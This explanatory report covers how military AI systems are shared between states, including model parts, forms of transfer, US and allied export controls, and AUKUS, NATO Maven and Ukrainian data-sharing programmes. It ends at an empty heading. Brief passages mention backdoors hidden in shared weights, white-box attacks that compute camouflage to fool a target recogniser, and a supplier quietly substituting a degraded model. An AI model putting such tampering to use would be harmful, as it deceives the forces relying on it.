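# Sharing Military AI Code with Allies and Rivals, and the Risk of Foreign Control or Tampering

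## What is handed over when a military shares an AI system?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find vehicles in drone footage, sort intelligence and help plan operations, but most did not build the systems they use. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind the most capable models, and that all fifty of the top-ranked general-purpose models come from those two countries. Customers have begun to worry about this dependence, and *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian research centre ICDS, calls on European allies to become able to use military AI, including advanced models, without the United States.

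A state with a military AI system must decide how much of it to share with an ally, or conceivably a rival. The recipient must consider whether the foreign builder, or the builder's government, could switch the system off or change it. Both answers depend on what is handed over, since "sharing the code" can mean several different things.

### The parts of an AI system

Source code is the set of human-readable instructions from which engineers build a program. An AI system has training code, which produces the model, and inference code, which runs the finished model. In a system that identifies objects in images, for example, the inference code takes in a picture, does the model's calculations and returns a label.

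Training produces the model weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A model often has billions of them, in large arrays, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). They start out random, and training adjusts them repeatedly to bring the model's outputs closer to the right ones. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI describes the weights as essentially the "knowledge" of the model.

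Training data are the examples from which a model learns. For a target recogniser, that means footage in which people have marked the trucks and tanks. Military systems differ from civilian ones in their data. SIPRI notes that the basic algorithms are general-purpose and mostly public, whereas many arms producers gather and label their own data or commission a private set. The secrets therefore tend to lie in the data and in the weights trained on them.

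The training pipeline is the code and procedures that collect and clean the data, run the training and test the result. According to the component guide in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), someone who has the data-processing code can reproduce the supply of data, and someone who has the training code can rebuild the model's structure and train it from end to end. The weights may also be several files. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists base weights, snapshots from partway through training, versions adapted to particular tasks and compressed versions, so an agreement to transfer "the weights" should specify which ones it covers.

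Configuration means the settings around a finished model, which determine what it refuses to do, how confident it must be before it raises an alarm, and what it records. In 2025 Claude, the American company Anthropic's language model, refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency had the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, the version for national security users, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commercial version has safeguards that can intervene during use. Claude Gov has only a monitor that scores prompts for risk. The monitor cannot affect the model, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

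Mission data are the files on threats and targets that a weapon's software needs, and that armed forces update separately from its code. The F-35 fighter gets new software loads every few months and has separate mission data files, which include its library of electronic threats, according to SLDinfo's *Software Upgradeability and the F-35 Global Enterprise* (2019). The library goes out of date when adversaries change their radar signals. Reprogramming has taken days or weeks but may soon take hours, according to Trimble's *Rapid Electronic Warfare Update System Set For F-35 Test*. A recipient can control this layer but little else. Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom have a joint laboratory where they can reprogramme mission data for their own missions, Jennings (2023) reported for the defence publisher Janes. The laboratory is on an American air base in Florida, according to Lockheed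 Martin's *Allies Strengthen F-35 Mission Data Partnership* (2024).

A learned recogniser blurs that division. The information it uses to recognise a tank is stored in its weights, rather than as an entry in a file that a technician can replace overnight, so adding a new kind of tank may require more training.

The last component is the hardware that runs the model. Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, so a ministry that downloads the file also needs racks of specialised processors. A drone's recogniser can be small enough to run on a circuit board inside the aircraft, but most states still get the chips from a foreign firm. According to Gupta (2026) in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, ninety per cent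 of India's AI computing runs on American servers, with chips manufactured in Taiwan.

### Why the source code reveals so little

The source code of a conventional program spells out what the program does. If a missile's software must not fire beyond 4,000 metres, a line of the code compares the range with 4,000, and a patient enough inspector will find it. A learned model has no line like this for an inspector to check.

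Imagine a toy recogniser that measures an object's length L in metres and its engine heat H on a scale from 0 to 10, and flags a tank whenever

w₁L + w₂H > 10.

That formula is the entire source code. Training supplies the weights w₁ and w₂. With w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1, a tank 7 metres long with a heat of 8 scores 11.5, and the program flags it. A bus 12 metres long with a heat of 3 scores 9, and the program does not flag it. If someone swaps the two weights without changing the code, the tank scores 11, the bus scores 13.5, and the program flags both.

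A reader could spot the problem in the toy model because it has only two weights, and each multiplies a named quantity. Real models have millions or billions of weights, and hardly any of them correspond to anything a person could name. A recipient who gets the code without the weights has the model's structure but not the values set by training. Missing code is easier to replace, because, as *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* points out, rewriting the inference software is usually simple. Very small differences in the rewritten software do sometimes disrupt the result.

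An inspector can read the conventional parts of the code to see whether the program contacts an outside server, whether it has an expiry date, and what happens to a label once the model has produced it. For the learned part, testers mostly have to rely on watching what the model does. Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model, testers give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human responses, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

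Researchers use the term "black-box access" when a person can only choose inputs and see outputs. White-box access means having the weights and the code that runs them, which lets the holder follow the model's internal calculations and change them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classes the training data, documentation and development code separately, as "outside-the-box" access. This distinction is useful because a recipient can have all the weights without knowing anything about where they came from.

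### Four forms of transfer

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the more access auditors have to an AI system, the closer they come to being able to rebuild it from scratch, leaving aside money and hardware. The same holds for militaries, so the ways of sharing a system can be ranked by how close they bring the recipient to rebuilding it.

The supplier (the company or armed force that built the system) gives away least with hosted access. The model runs on the supplier's computers, and the recipient sends in questions or pictures and gets answers back. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everybody, including government users in allied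 countries, who got no warning.

A local copy is a model installed on computers the recipient controls, and it does not change unless someone replaces or retrains it. If the copy is sealed, the recipient can run it but cannot read or extract the weights. Google Cloud already sells a product close to a sealed local copy. Its *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes Gemini models on dedicated hardware connected to the customer's own network. The product protects the weights while in use, partly through attestation, which is cryptographic evidence from hardware of which software it is running. Google manages that hardware, so the customer does not fully control it. Google Cloud also offers an air-gapped version, cut off from outside networks, and SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists Singapore's Centre for Strategic Infocomm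 Technologies among the early adopters.

The supplier's position is similar with Claude on the Pentagon's systems. The district court found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and cannot see the prompts. Anthropic also cannot patch the model like ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which replaces the old one after new tests. These limits do more to settle the worry about remote interference than the worry about dependence, because the deployed copy becomes outdated and the military relies on the supplier for a newer one. At a hearing in May 2026, the appeals judge Gregory Katsas remarked that AI in three months "will be totally different from the AI of today", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

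The next option is to hand over weights that the recipient can fine-tune, which means training the existing model further to change its weights and so its behaviour. Woodward and Rogoyski report that most countries with national AI programmes fine-tune open-weight models on local data, at a fraction of the cost of training a model from scratch. Holding the weights also makes white-box attacks possible, which use the model's internals to calculate the small change to an input that will most mislead it. Casper and colleagues also describe an intermediate arrangement in which a user can run any process on the model, including fine-tuning, but cannot copy the weights.

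The full set adds the training data and the pipeline. Among public models, OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, includes the full set, while DeepSeek-R1 and the Mistral models provide weights without the data, according to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026). The value of these additions depends on what the recipient can afford. If the present trend continues, a single training run for a large frontier model will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, so a small state could do little with the full set for one. A drone's recognition model is far smaller, and having the full set for it would probably make the recipient independent of the supplier.

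The table shows what each side can do in practice, which may differ from what it has agreed to. Anthropic, for instance, limited military use by contract but had no technical means of enforcing those limits.

| Form of transfer | Who can run it | Who can inspect it | Who can alter it | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The recipient, while the supplier keeps the service up | The recipient sees inputs and outputs; the supplier sees the model and perhaps the recipient's queries | The supplier, at any time | The supplier at once, by choice or on its government's order |
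| Sealed local copy | The recipient, on approved hardware | The recipient can test it freely but not open it | The supplier, by sending a new version | The supplier, only if it kept a connection or an expiring licence |
| Weights the recipient can fine-tune | The recipient, on any adequate hardware | The recipient sees the weights but not the training data | The recipient | Nobody, though the supplier can withhold later versions |
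| Full set with data and pipeline | The recipient, which can also train successors | The recipient sees everything | The recipient | Nobody |

### Parties with different wishes

The supplier is distinct from the supplier state, meaning the supplier's government, and their interests can differ. The company had a commercial reason to keep serving its paying customers abroad, but its government stopped it with the June order.

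The dispute over Claude was more open. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, Anthropic would not drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. The district court ruled that designation unlawful in August 2026. An appeals court upheld a parallel one in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States was both supplier state and recipient, so it had more leverage than a foreign recipient would have had, including its own courts and purchasing power. Even so, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that it found the model hard to remove from critical systems, and that months later outsiders could not tell whether it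 had an adequate replacement.

Recipients generally want to be able to modify the systems they buy. According to Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, the Pentagon seeks rights to modify and upgrade its AI systems with or without the original contractor, partly because earlier contractors had exclusive control over that work.

The recipient state also has an approving authority, which decides whether the armed force may use the system, and for what. The authority can disagree with the force's operators, because they want the newest model and it wants one that stays the same long enough to test.

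*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) divides a state's control over a military AI system into six parts: which outputs may inform which actions, which model does which task, which version runs, what the system refuses, what the records contain, and who gives final approval. The list is useful, though the paper's argument is conceptual and includes no experiment. Holding the weights lets a state choose which version runs, but it does not determine who approves a strike.

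### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, Orrin, a company in the state of Arvia, has built a model that labels objects such as trucks, tanks and people in drone video. (Trope recounts that Google did similar work for the Pentagon under Project Maven.) The air force of neighbouring Belmar uses the model, which Belmar's weapons directorate has approved for surveillance but not for choosing targets. If the two governments fall out, what can each party do the next day?

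If Belmar has hosted access, its drones send video to Orrin's servers, where the model labels it. If Arvia orders Orrin to stop, Belmar loses the labels within hours. Orrin may dislike the order, since Belmar pays well, but it must obey Arvian law. Arvia could also leave the service running while Orrin substitutes a model that misses more tanks, without telling Belmar. Belmar's directorate can't prevent changes to the model, so about all it can do is withdraw its approval and return the work to human analysts.

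If each drone carries a sealed copy of the model on a board, little changes between Monday and Tuesday. The model keeps producing labels, Orrin sees none of the video, and the directorate's approval still applies to the version in the aircraft. If the board needs a renewal key from Orrin, Belmar can use the model only until the key expires. Later, Arvia's army covers its tanks with a new netting, and the model misses half of them. Belmar can measure the failure on its own footage but cannot fix it.

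If Orrin had handed over weights that Belmar could fine-tune, Belmar's engineers would collect a few thousand pictures of netted tanks and train the model further, and the directorate would have a changed model to examine. Arvia could not take the file back. It could protest if Belmar passed the file to a third country without the supplier state's consent, which such transfers usually require. The problem would be worse if Arvia's own drones carried the same model, because Belmar could calculate which paint pattern makes it mistake a tank for a truck. Belmar, in turn, would not know what Orrin had trained the model on, and the weights could contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present.

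With the full set, Belmar can discard any footage it distrusts and train a successor without Orrin. It still needs chips and competent people. If Arvia supplies the chips, it can still withhold them, but otherwise it has little left to bargain with. Arvia may also lose more by sharing the training footage than by sharing the model, because the footage shows how well Arvian sensors work and where Arvian drones have flown.

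So Arvia had good reason to offer as little as it could, and Belmar had good reason to ask for as much as it could. When an owner shares a system, what secrets does it give up, and how much of its power to stop the system does it lose? What does a recipient risk by accepting a system that its maker may still be able to access?

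## Who decides whether AI code may leave the country?

Several departments in Washington decide whether a military AI system may go abroad. The Pentagon controls the release of classified military information, the State Department licenses arms exports, and the Commerce Department licenses civilian technology that also has military uses. Suppose Norway's army asks an American company for a model that finds armoured vehicles in drone video and passes their positions to the artillery. The army wants as much of the code as it can get, as well as the weights, so that its engineers can fine-tune the model on footage shot in snow.

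Norway could buy the model through the US government or directly from the company. Government sales generally need no export licence, but direct commercial sales do (Esau 2024, *The trojan submarine*). According to Pentagon figures, more than 90 per cent of American arms exports to Australia go through the government channel. This example uses a direct purchase from the company because that route passes through every office.

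### Releasing classified information

If the model, its training footage or its manuals are classified, an official must first approve their release to Norway under the National Disclosure Policy. For each country and category of military information, the policy sets the highest classification level that officials may release on their own authority. To release anything above that level, they need an exception from an interagency committee.

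The Pentagon's directive on the policy sets five conditions for releasing information. The release must fit American foreign policy towards the recipient and be consistent with American military security. The recipient must protect the information about as well as the United States does. The United States must gain at least as much as the information is worth. Officials may release only what the purpose requires. In an equipment sale, they therefore release information on operation, maintenance and training, but withhold research data and production know-how.

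That last condition is hard to apply to AI. Knowing how to operate a howitzer is fairly easy to separate from knowing how to make one. Norway would regard fine-tuning as maintenance, because the model has to keep up with new vehicles and terrain. But fine-tuning uses some of the same code and methods as the original training, and a cautious official could call those production know-how.

Esau argues that reforming these reviews and the habit of marking documents as not releasable to foreigners would do more for allied work on new technology than loosening the export regulations. That is plausible, but outsiders can't easily check it because the ceilings for individual countries are not public.

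### Finding the model on a list

The company must also work out which export regulations apply. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover everything on the US Munitions List. The department keeps that list for articles and services that give "a critical military or intelligence advantage", according to a 2025 Federal Register notice. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items (civilian products with military applications).

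Several entries come close to describing Norway's model. According to eCFR's *The United States Munitions List*, the government's online text, Category XII covers fire control systems and multispectral imaging systems that automatically identify military targets. Category VIII includes control systems for drone swarms, including armed drones that coordinate their targeting. Technical data directly related to these items are also controlled. A model that feeds information to the artillery probably belongs in Category XII, but the entries describe sensors and weapons, so the company has to work out how they apply to a file of numbers.

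Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* argues that source code, weights and even training data can count as technical data if someone designed or adapted them for a listed weapon. The firm sells advice to exporters and so has a reason to read the rules broadly, but its reading follows from the wide definition of technical data. A general language model for summarising reports would more likely fall under the EAR, but could come under the ITAR if a company adapted it for a weapon.

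The developer's intentions can matter as much as the product. Some of the imaging entries apply only to systems "specially designed" for a military user. A system does not meet that description if its makers developed it for both military and civilian customers and have documents from the time to prove it. Two companies could build nearly identical recognisers and face different regulations because one had planned from the start to sell to forestry services as well. A company that is unsure can ask the State Department for a ruling.

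### The licence and its conditions

Once the company knows that the ITAR apply, it asks State for a licence. State considers foreign policy, human rights and national security, and may send the application to the Pentagon for a technical review. According to Esau, State receives about 23,000 applications a year, and applicants wait just under 40 days on average. For a sale to a NATO member such as Norway, State must also notify Congress 15 days before issuing the licence if the sale includes more than $25 million of major military equipment, or more than $100 million of military goods and services.

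Sending American engineers to help with the fine-tuning needs authorisation too, because the ITAR cover "defense services" as well as goods. In its final rule on the AUKUS exemption (Federal Register, 2025), State explained that it wants American expertise to be used in line with American policy, even when no technical data is transferred. An American consultant who improved a Norwegian model using only Norwegian footage might still need State's approval.

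The licence also limits what Norway can do with the model afterwards. Norway needs American consent to retransfer the model to Ukraine. A Norwegian firm that builds the model into its own drone needs the same consent to sell the drone to Poland. Esau points out that the EAR stop applying to some foreign products when the American share of their content is small enough, whereas the ITAR have no such threshold. One controlled component brings the whole product under American control, which exporters call the "ITAR taint".

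Norway's fine-tuned weights probably still count as American for this purpose, because they descend from controlled ones. Without a minimum threshold, it is hard to see how much retraining would release them from control. The State Department took a similar position in the AUKUS rule, confirming that articles made abroad from exported technical data remain subject to its retransfer rules.

After export, the State Department checks on some commercial sales through its Blue Lantern programme, and the Pentagon checks on government sales through Golden Sentry. These checks suit hardware better than software. An inspector can count the missiles in a store and compare their serial numbers with the records, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal it. SIPRI notes that authorities need specialised audits and digital forensics to detect and prove unlicensed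 software transfers. Norway's strongest reason to comply may be that it wants the next version of the model.

### Why showing code can be an export

The company might have broken the rules before Norway received anything. Under the ITAR, giving controlled technical data to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, usually called a deemed export. Someone who has learned how a targeting system works can take that knowledge home without carrying anything through customs. Friling Law's examples of deemed exports include access to a code repository, a debugging session and a video call about system design.

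Permanent residents count as US persons for this purpose, but engineers on ordinary work visas do not. If the company employs a Norwegian engineer on such a visa, it needs authorisation before that engineer opens the controlled code, even if it never sells anything to Norway.

This rule makes more sense for source code than for weights. An engineer who reads a tracking algorithm may remember how it works, but nobody can memorise a billion weights. The danger with weights is that someone copies the file, so the useful precaution is to limit who can download it.

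Allied armed forces face the same rule when they maintain American equipment. The researcher Tom Corben complained that trade controls apply "if an Australian technician is even allowed to look at that technology", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS Nations Should Exempt More Tech From Trade Controls, Researcher Says* (2025).

### The exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom

If the request had come from Australia, the company might not have needed a licence. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the AUKUS security partnership in 2021 to cooperate on nuclear-powered submarines and, later, advanced technologies including AI. Since September 2024, an exemption has allowed the three countries to trade most ITAR items without licences.

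eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation* lists the conditions. The transfer must be to or within the three countries, and each party must be a national government body, a registered American exporter or a vetted "Authorized User". State counted more than 700 Australian and British Authorized Users by December 2025. The transfer must also fall below the values that require notice to Congress, and it must not involve making significant military equipment abroad. The item must not be on the Excluded Technology List. Other laws, including those on classified material, still apply, so an exempt transfer needs no licence but still requires the disclosure decision.

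State changed its treatment of source code while writing that list. The May 2024 draft held back source code for a range of weapons, including fire control and damage assessment systems, according to Akin Gump's *DDTC Proposes ITAR Changes for Australia and the United Kingdom*. Five commenters objected, and some pointed out that partners need source code to develop and integrate systems together. State deleted the entry that August, along with another on source code for night vision equipment (Federal Register, 2024).

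The list as it stood in December 2025, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126*, has no entry for AI or for source code as such. It can still exclude both indirectly, because most entries cover an article and the technical data directly related to it. The list includes most missile technology, the F-22 fighter, cluster munitions and various classified countermeasures. An artillery recogniser would probably qualify for the exemption, but a similar model built into the seeker of a long-range missile would not.

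The missile technology entry covers drones with a range of 300 kilometres or more, but not the control systems that let drones operate as a swarm. Oddly, an American company may therefore be able to send Australia the swarm software without a licence, but not the long-range drone it controls. Newer kinds of AI could be harder to export, because Category XXI of the Munitions List is for items that do not fit elsewhere, and the exemption excludes whatever State puts there unless State specifically makes it eligible.

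State checked three months of licence requests for Australia and the United Kingdom against the list to see how much it holds back. About 18 per cent concerned items that the list would exclude, and State processed those in 16.6 days on average. That is a modest delay, but the average doesn't show how long the hardest cases took, and State did not give separate figures for AI. Sending an item on to a fourth country still requires American authorisation, and State rejected a proposal to let the country making the retransfer approve it instead.

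In 2026 the governments mainly urged companies to use the exemption more. Senior Australian and American officials exchanged letters on 18 February agreeing that companies should use exemptions where they apply "rather than defaulting to licence applications", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS [and GWEO]*. The letters did not change the law, but they suggest that some companies were still applying for licences they didn't need. Their caution is understandable, because exporters must judge for themselves whether the exemption applies, State refuses to confirm whether a particular item is on the excluded list, and a wrong guess can be an export violation. A licence takes a few weeks but gives a company written permission.

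### Whose rules are they?

Australia and the United Kingdom had to change their own laws to qualify. Greenwalt and Corben, in *AUKUS enablers*, complain that the two countries copied American controls when all three partners could have written a common standard. In August 2024, they expected the draft reforms to make 70 to 80 per cent of trade among the three licence-free, but thought the reforms excluded many of the technologies the partnership was meant to develop.

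*Comments on AUKUS Exemption* (2024), from the American aerospace manufacturers' association AIA, argued that AUKUS could not succeed unless the State Department changed its rules on products derived from American technology. The final rule kept those products under the retransfer rules.

Esau agrees that the reforms produced a regime "dominated by U.S. interests", but defends the United States for insisting on them. Before 2024, Australia and the United Kingdom mostly did not control transfers to foreigners within their own borders, and Australia had trouble prosecuting veterans who trained foreign militaries. A blanket exemption in 2021 could have let rivals obtain American technology through U.S. allies. The State Department had already revoked Canada's exemption in 1999 after identifying 19 criminal cases of improper export or re-export, and it restored a modified version only after Canada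 had tightened its controls.

The two positions are compatible. Australia and the United Kingdom had real gaps in their controls, and closing them also gave Washington more influence over their defence industries. Reformers do not intend to reduce that influence. *Four Defense Export Reforms for the United States* (Embree and Fein, 2026), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, proposes a shorter excluded list and similar privileges for more allies, but with the whole arrangement "U.S.-controlled" and each country's privileges revocable. Under those terms, a buyer of AI would still depend on American goodwill for a licence-free transfer.

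The critics have a weaker case if they expect export reform alone to open up military AI. Esau observes that private companies do most of the leading work on AI, and that much of it falls under the EAR, which the AUKUS exemption from the ITAR does not cover. The AUKUS countries had also developed a common algorithm for surveillance data before the exemption took effect.

### Why AI fits control lists badly

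Export control lists work best for items with properties an official can measure, such as a rocket motor's thrust. AI is harder to control this way, as Kolja Brockmann explains in a 2026 SIPRI analysis. More than forty states coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose lists treat AI as either "software" or "technology", with a separate test for each.

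Software that a control list does not name is controlled only if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology, which includes technical data such as models and formulae, is controlled only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled level of performance. Software and technology in the public domain are generally exempt.

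Basic learning algorithms are too general-purpose to meet the "required" test in most cases. Training data are harder to classify. Raw video of a road has no particular military purpose, but a military purpose becomes clearer once someone selects the frames that contain tanks and labels the tanks by type. A model trained on those frames is even easier to connect to a weapon. Models are difficult to classify when their makers designed them for many purposes and a buyer later adapts them for war.

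States also have "catch-all" controls for unlisted items, but under the common standards these apply only to weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, or to military use in countries under a UN arms embargo. They would not cover a general-purpose model exported for conventional use by the army of a country that is not under such an embargo. National authorities interpret "specially designed" differently, so an exporter may need a licence in one country for a model that could be exported from another without one.

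Brockmann suggests that states publish guidance on how they apply the two tests, name the end uses that should trigger controls (such as fully autonomous weapons), and add specific sensitive systems such as facial recognition to the control lists. He would also extend the military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations. The guidance would be the easiest to provide and would help honest exporters soonest, but it would not settle the multi-purpose cases. SIPRI acknowledges that controlling every widely applicable model would seriously disrupt commercial trade.

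### The attempt to control weights directly

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion put the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) on the dual-use control list. The department set a threshold of at least 10²⁶ calculations used in training, to try to avoid having to judge a model's purpose.

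A common estimate of that figure is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of text the model learns from. A model with a trillion parameters reaches the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with an exception for firms based in 18 close partner countries, including Norway, Australia and the United Kingdom. Open weights were exempt, as were closed models less capable than the best open ones.

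The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier.

The rule would have done little about Norway's request in any case. A drone's recogniser needs far less computing than the threshold, and would remain under the ITAR if it belonged on the Munitions List. The threshold was easy to apply to large general models, because a developer knows roughly how much computing it has used. But anyone refused a closed American model could turn to an open one, such as China's Kimi K3. In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that any future ones should be narrow. American law directs the Commerce Department to consider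 whether a technology is available abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether they would limit its spread.

After the withdrawal, companies and foreign customers had no general rule telling them in advance which model weights would need a licence. The government could still control advanced models, as its June 2026 order to Anthropic showed.

### How other exporters decide

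The United Kingdom divides the work similarly. A joint unit in the business department handles export licences, while the Ministry of Defence approves the release of classified items and information through a procedure called Form 680. Historically, the British system differed most from the American one in its controls after a sale and within the country. Esau notes that it had no equivalent of the American end-use checks and did not generally control domestic transfers. In 2024 the ministry extended Form 680 to cover the release of ITAR material to foreigners, including those already in the country. A British laboratory working on an American targeting model may therefore need its own government's approval before showing it to a foreign colleague.

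In August 2020 China's government added personalised recommendation technology and several AI interface technologies to its catalogue of restricted exports. Exporters can recognise their products in these named entries more easily than in a phrase like "specially designed", but the entries also cover ordinary commercial technology. At the time, the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The additions meant that ByteDance would need the Chinese government's permission to include the app's recommendation algorithm in a sale.

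## What do allies gain from sharing, and what does the owner risk?

Even when the law allows a government to send a model abroad, it must decide whether it will get enough in return. Allied forces fight together, so it helps if they can read each other's sensors. Each ally also has data the others lack. Ukraine has millions of pictures of Russian equipment in the field, and Australia has sonar recordings from its own navy. Training data from American exercises alone probably includes little of either.

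AUKUS, NATO and Ukraine all run programmes based on this reasoning, but the programmes differ considerably in what partners share.

### Common software for submarine hunters and drones

All three AUKUS countries fly the P-8, a Boeing patrol aircraft that finds submarines by dropping sonobuoys. These floating devices pick up underwater sound and radio it back. The three countries worked together on an algorithm that lets each of them process data from the others' sonobuoys, according to Pentagon official Michael Horowitz in Breaking Defense's *P-8 ‘trilateral algorithm’ to hit field this year* (2024). The United States had 120 of the aircraft at the time, Australia 12 and the United Kingdom nine. Australia and the United Kingdom presumably gain the most, because their small fleets can't cover much of an ocean on their own.

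The partners share the software they wrote and, through it, their sonobuoy data. The data may be more sensitive than the software, because they show what a country can hear, where it has put its buoys and which submarines it is following. Even close intelligence partners guard that information carefully.

Horowitz expected the algorithm to enter service before the end of 2024. In June 2026 a British minister told Parliament that the RAF still only planned to fly the AUKUS algorithms on its P-8s, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Boeing P-8* (2026). Britain had helped to write the software and was receiving data and lessons from partners that had already deployed it, but was not yet running it. The minister did not say whether Britain holds the source code.

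The three countries have exchanged the models themselves more in their work on autonomous vehicles. In April 2023 they flew a mixed swarm at Upavon in southern England to find and track military targets. They swapped AI models and retrained them in flight, according to US PACOM's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial* (2023). They must therefore have shared the model weights, and they also shared some of the underlying data. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) reported that at a later exercise in the United States, a team on the ground worked on target-detection models for simulated strikes while the three countries' aircraft flew together.

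Retraining in the field could save a lot of time. If the swarm keeps missing a type of launcher that an Australian analyst has just labelled, the partners can correct the model and share the new weights, whereas an air force with a sealed copy would have to wait for its supplier. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS* (2026) reports that the three governments are building an "AI Toolbox" for training, retraining and sharing models, and have tested early versions at a British army experiment. If the toolbox includes the training code, the partners will be close to sharing the full set of data, weights and pipeline, at least for small recognisers.

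Other AUKUS work looks more like ordinary procurement. Britain is to lead in developing three payloads for underwater drones, including a sonar and a sensor for detecting submarines. All three countries' navies should be able to use them from 2027. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats*, published after an exercise in San Diego in October 2026, describes the equipment but does not mention who will hold its software.

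Nearly all of this information comes from the governments that run the programmes. Their announcements show that the partners can exchange models and fly together. They don't include detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how much better a shared model is than the one each country would have built alone.

### What NATO bought with Maven

NATO bought its shared system, the Maven Smart System, from the American firm Palantir. The system combines data from satellites, radar and other sources and applies AI models to them to help officers plan operations and choose targets. NATO's communications agency completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, six months after setting out what it needed, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). This was one of the fastest purchases in the alliance's history. NATO bought the system without competition, as Janes (2025) reported,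 from a supplier whose system nine member countries already used.

By June 2026 Maven met all of the military command's requirements and had clearance to run on NATO's classified network, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). It now has more than 10,000 users.

In SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs NATO's Maven task force, describes the arrangement as "full sovereignty" and says NATO owns its data, runs the software on its own servers and controls every update. A Palantir employee added that the alliance owns the software. Taken at face value, these statements mean that NATO has a local copy of the software, but neither speaker mentioned source code or a right to change it. A customer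 can decide when to install an update without being able to write one. The AI models are easier to replace than the platform, because Maven accepts models from several suppliers, including the French company Mistral and the American company Meta.

Reuters' *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* reports that NATO's top commander, US general Alexus Grynkewich, said he had found nothing else that could combine such varied data as flexibly as Maven. Germany seems willing to accept less. Its shortlist for a national system leaves out Palantir, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the candidates on it could, within a year, do about 80 per cent of what Germany needs. The Netherlands, which uses some Palantir software, wants a European replacement within two years.

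It is hard to judge whether NATO paid a fair price for that flexibility. The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026) reports that neither side has disclosed the contract's value, although one outlet put it at 480 million euros.

### Sharing data and test ranges

Ukraine lets partners train AI models on its battlefield data and take the models away, while the data stays in Ukraine. Its defence ministry has collected and labelled five million frames of battlefield video showing tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. Companies sign a licence and train their own models on the ministry's platform, Avengers Labs, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026) explains that they do this without direct access to Ukraine's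 sensitive databases.

The ministry says that a detector trained on these frames finds 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time and handles more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The ministry does not say how often the detector marks something that isn't a target, which a buyer would also want to know.

In August 2026 the United Kingdom became the first foreign partner to get access, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. In exchange, it offered the help of British universities, researchers and companies. Both sides seem to benefit, since Britain could not collect such footage itself without going to war, and Ukraine gets engineers while the footage is still current.

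Allies can also share test sites. Stanley-Lockman (2021) noted in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* that the United States already had testing agreements with eleven countries, under which one side pays to use the other's facilities. Success on an unfamiliar foreign range is better evidence that a model is reliable than another success at home, and it gives the ally a reason to trust the result. The owner hands over very little because it can run the system itself and take it home, although the host learns something about how well the system performs.

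Stanley-Lockman thought that paying to use existing ranges would be quicker than building joint ones, which need a shared budget. There is some precedent for tests leading to common equipment, as a separate American programme that tests allied technology had led to purchases in 280 projects over forty years.

### The argument over Genesis

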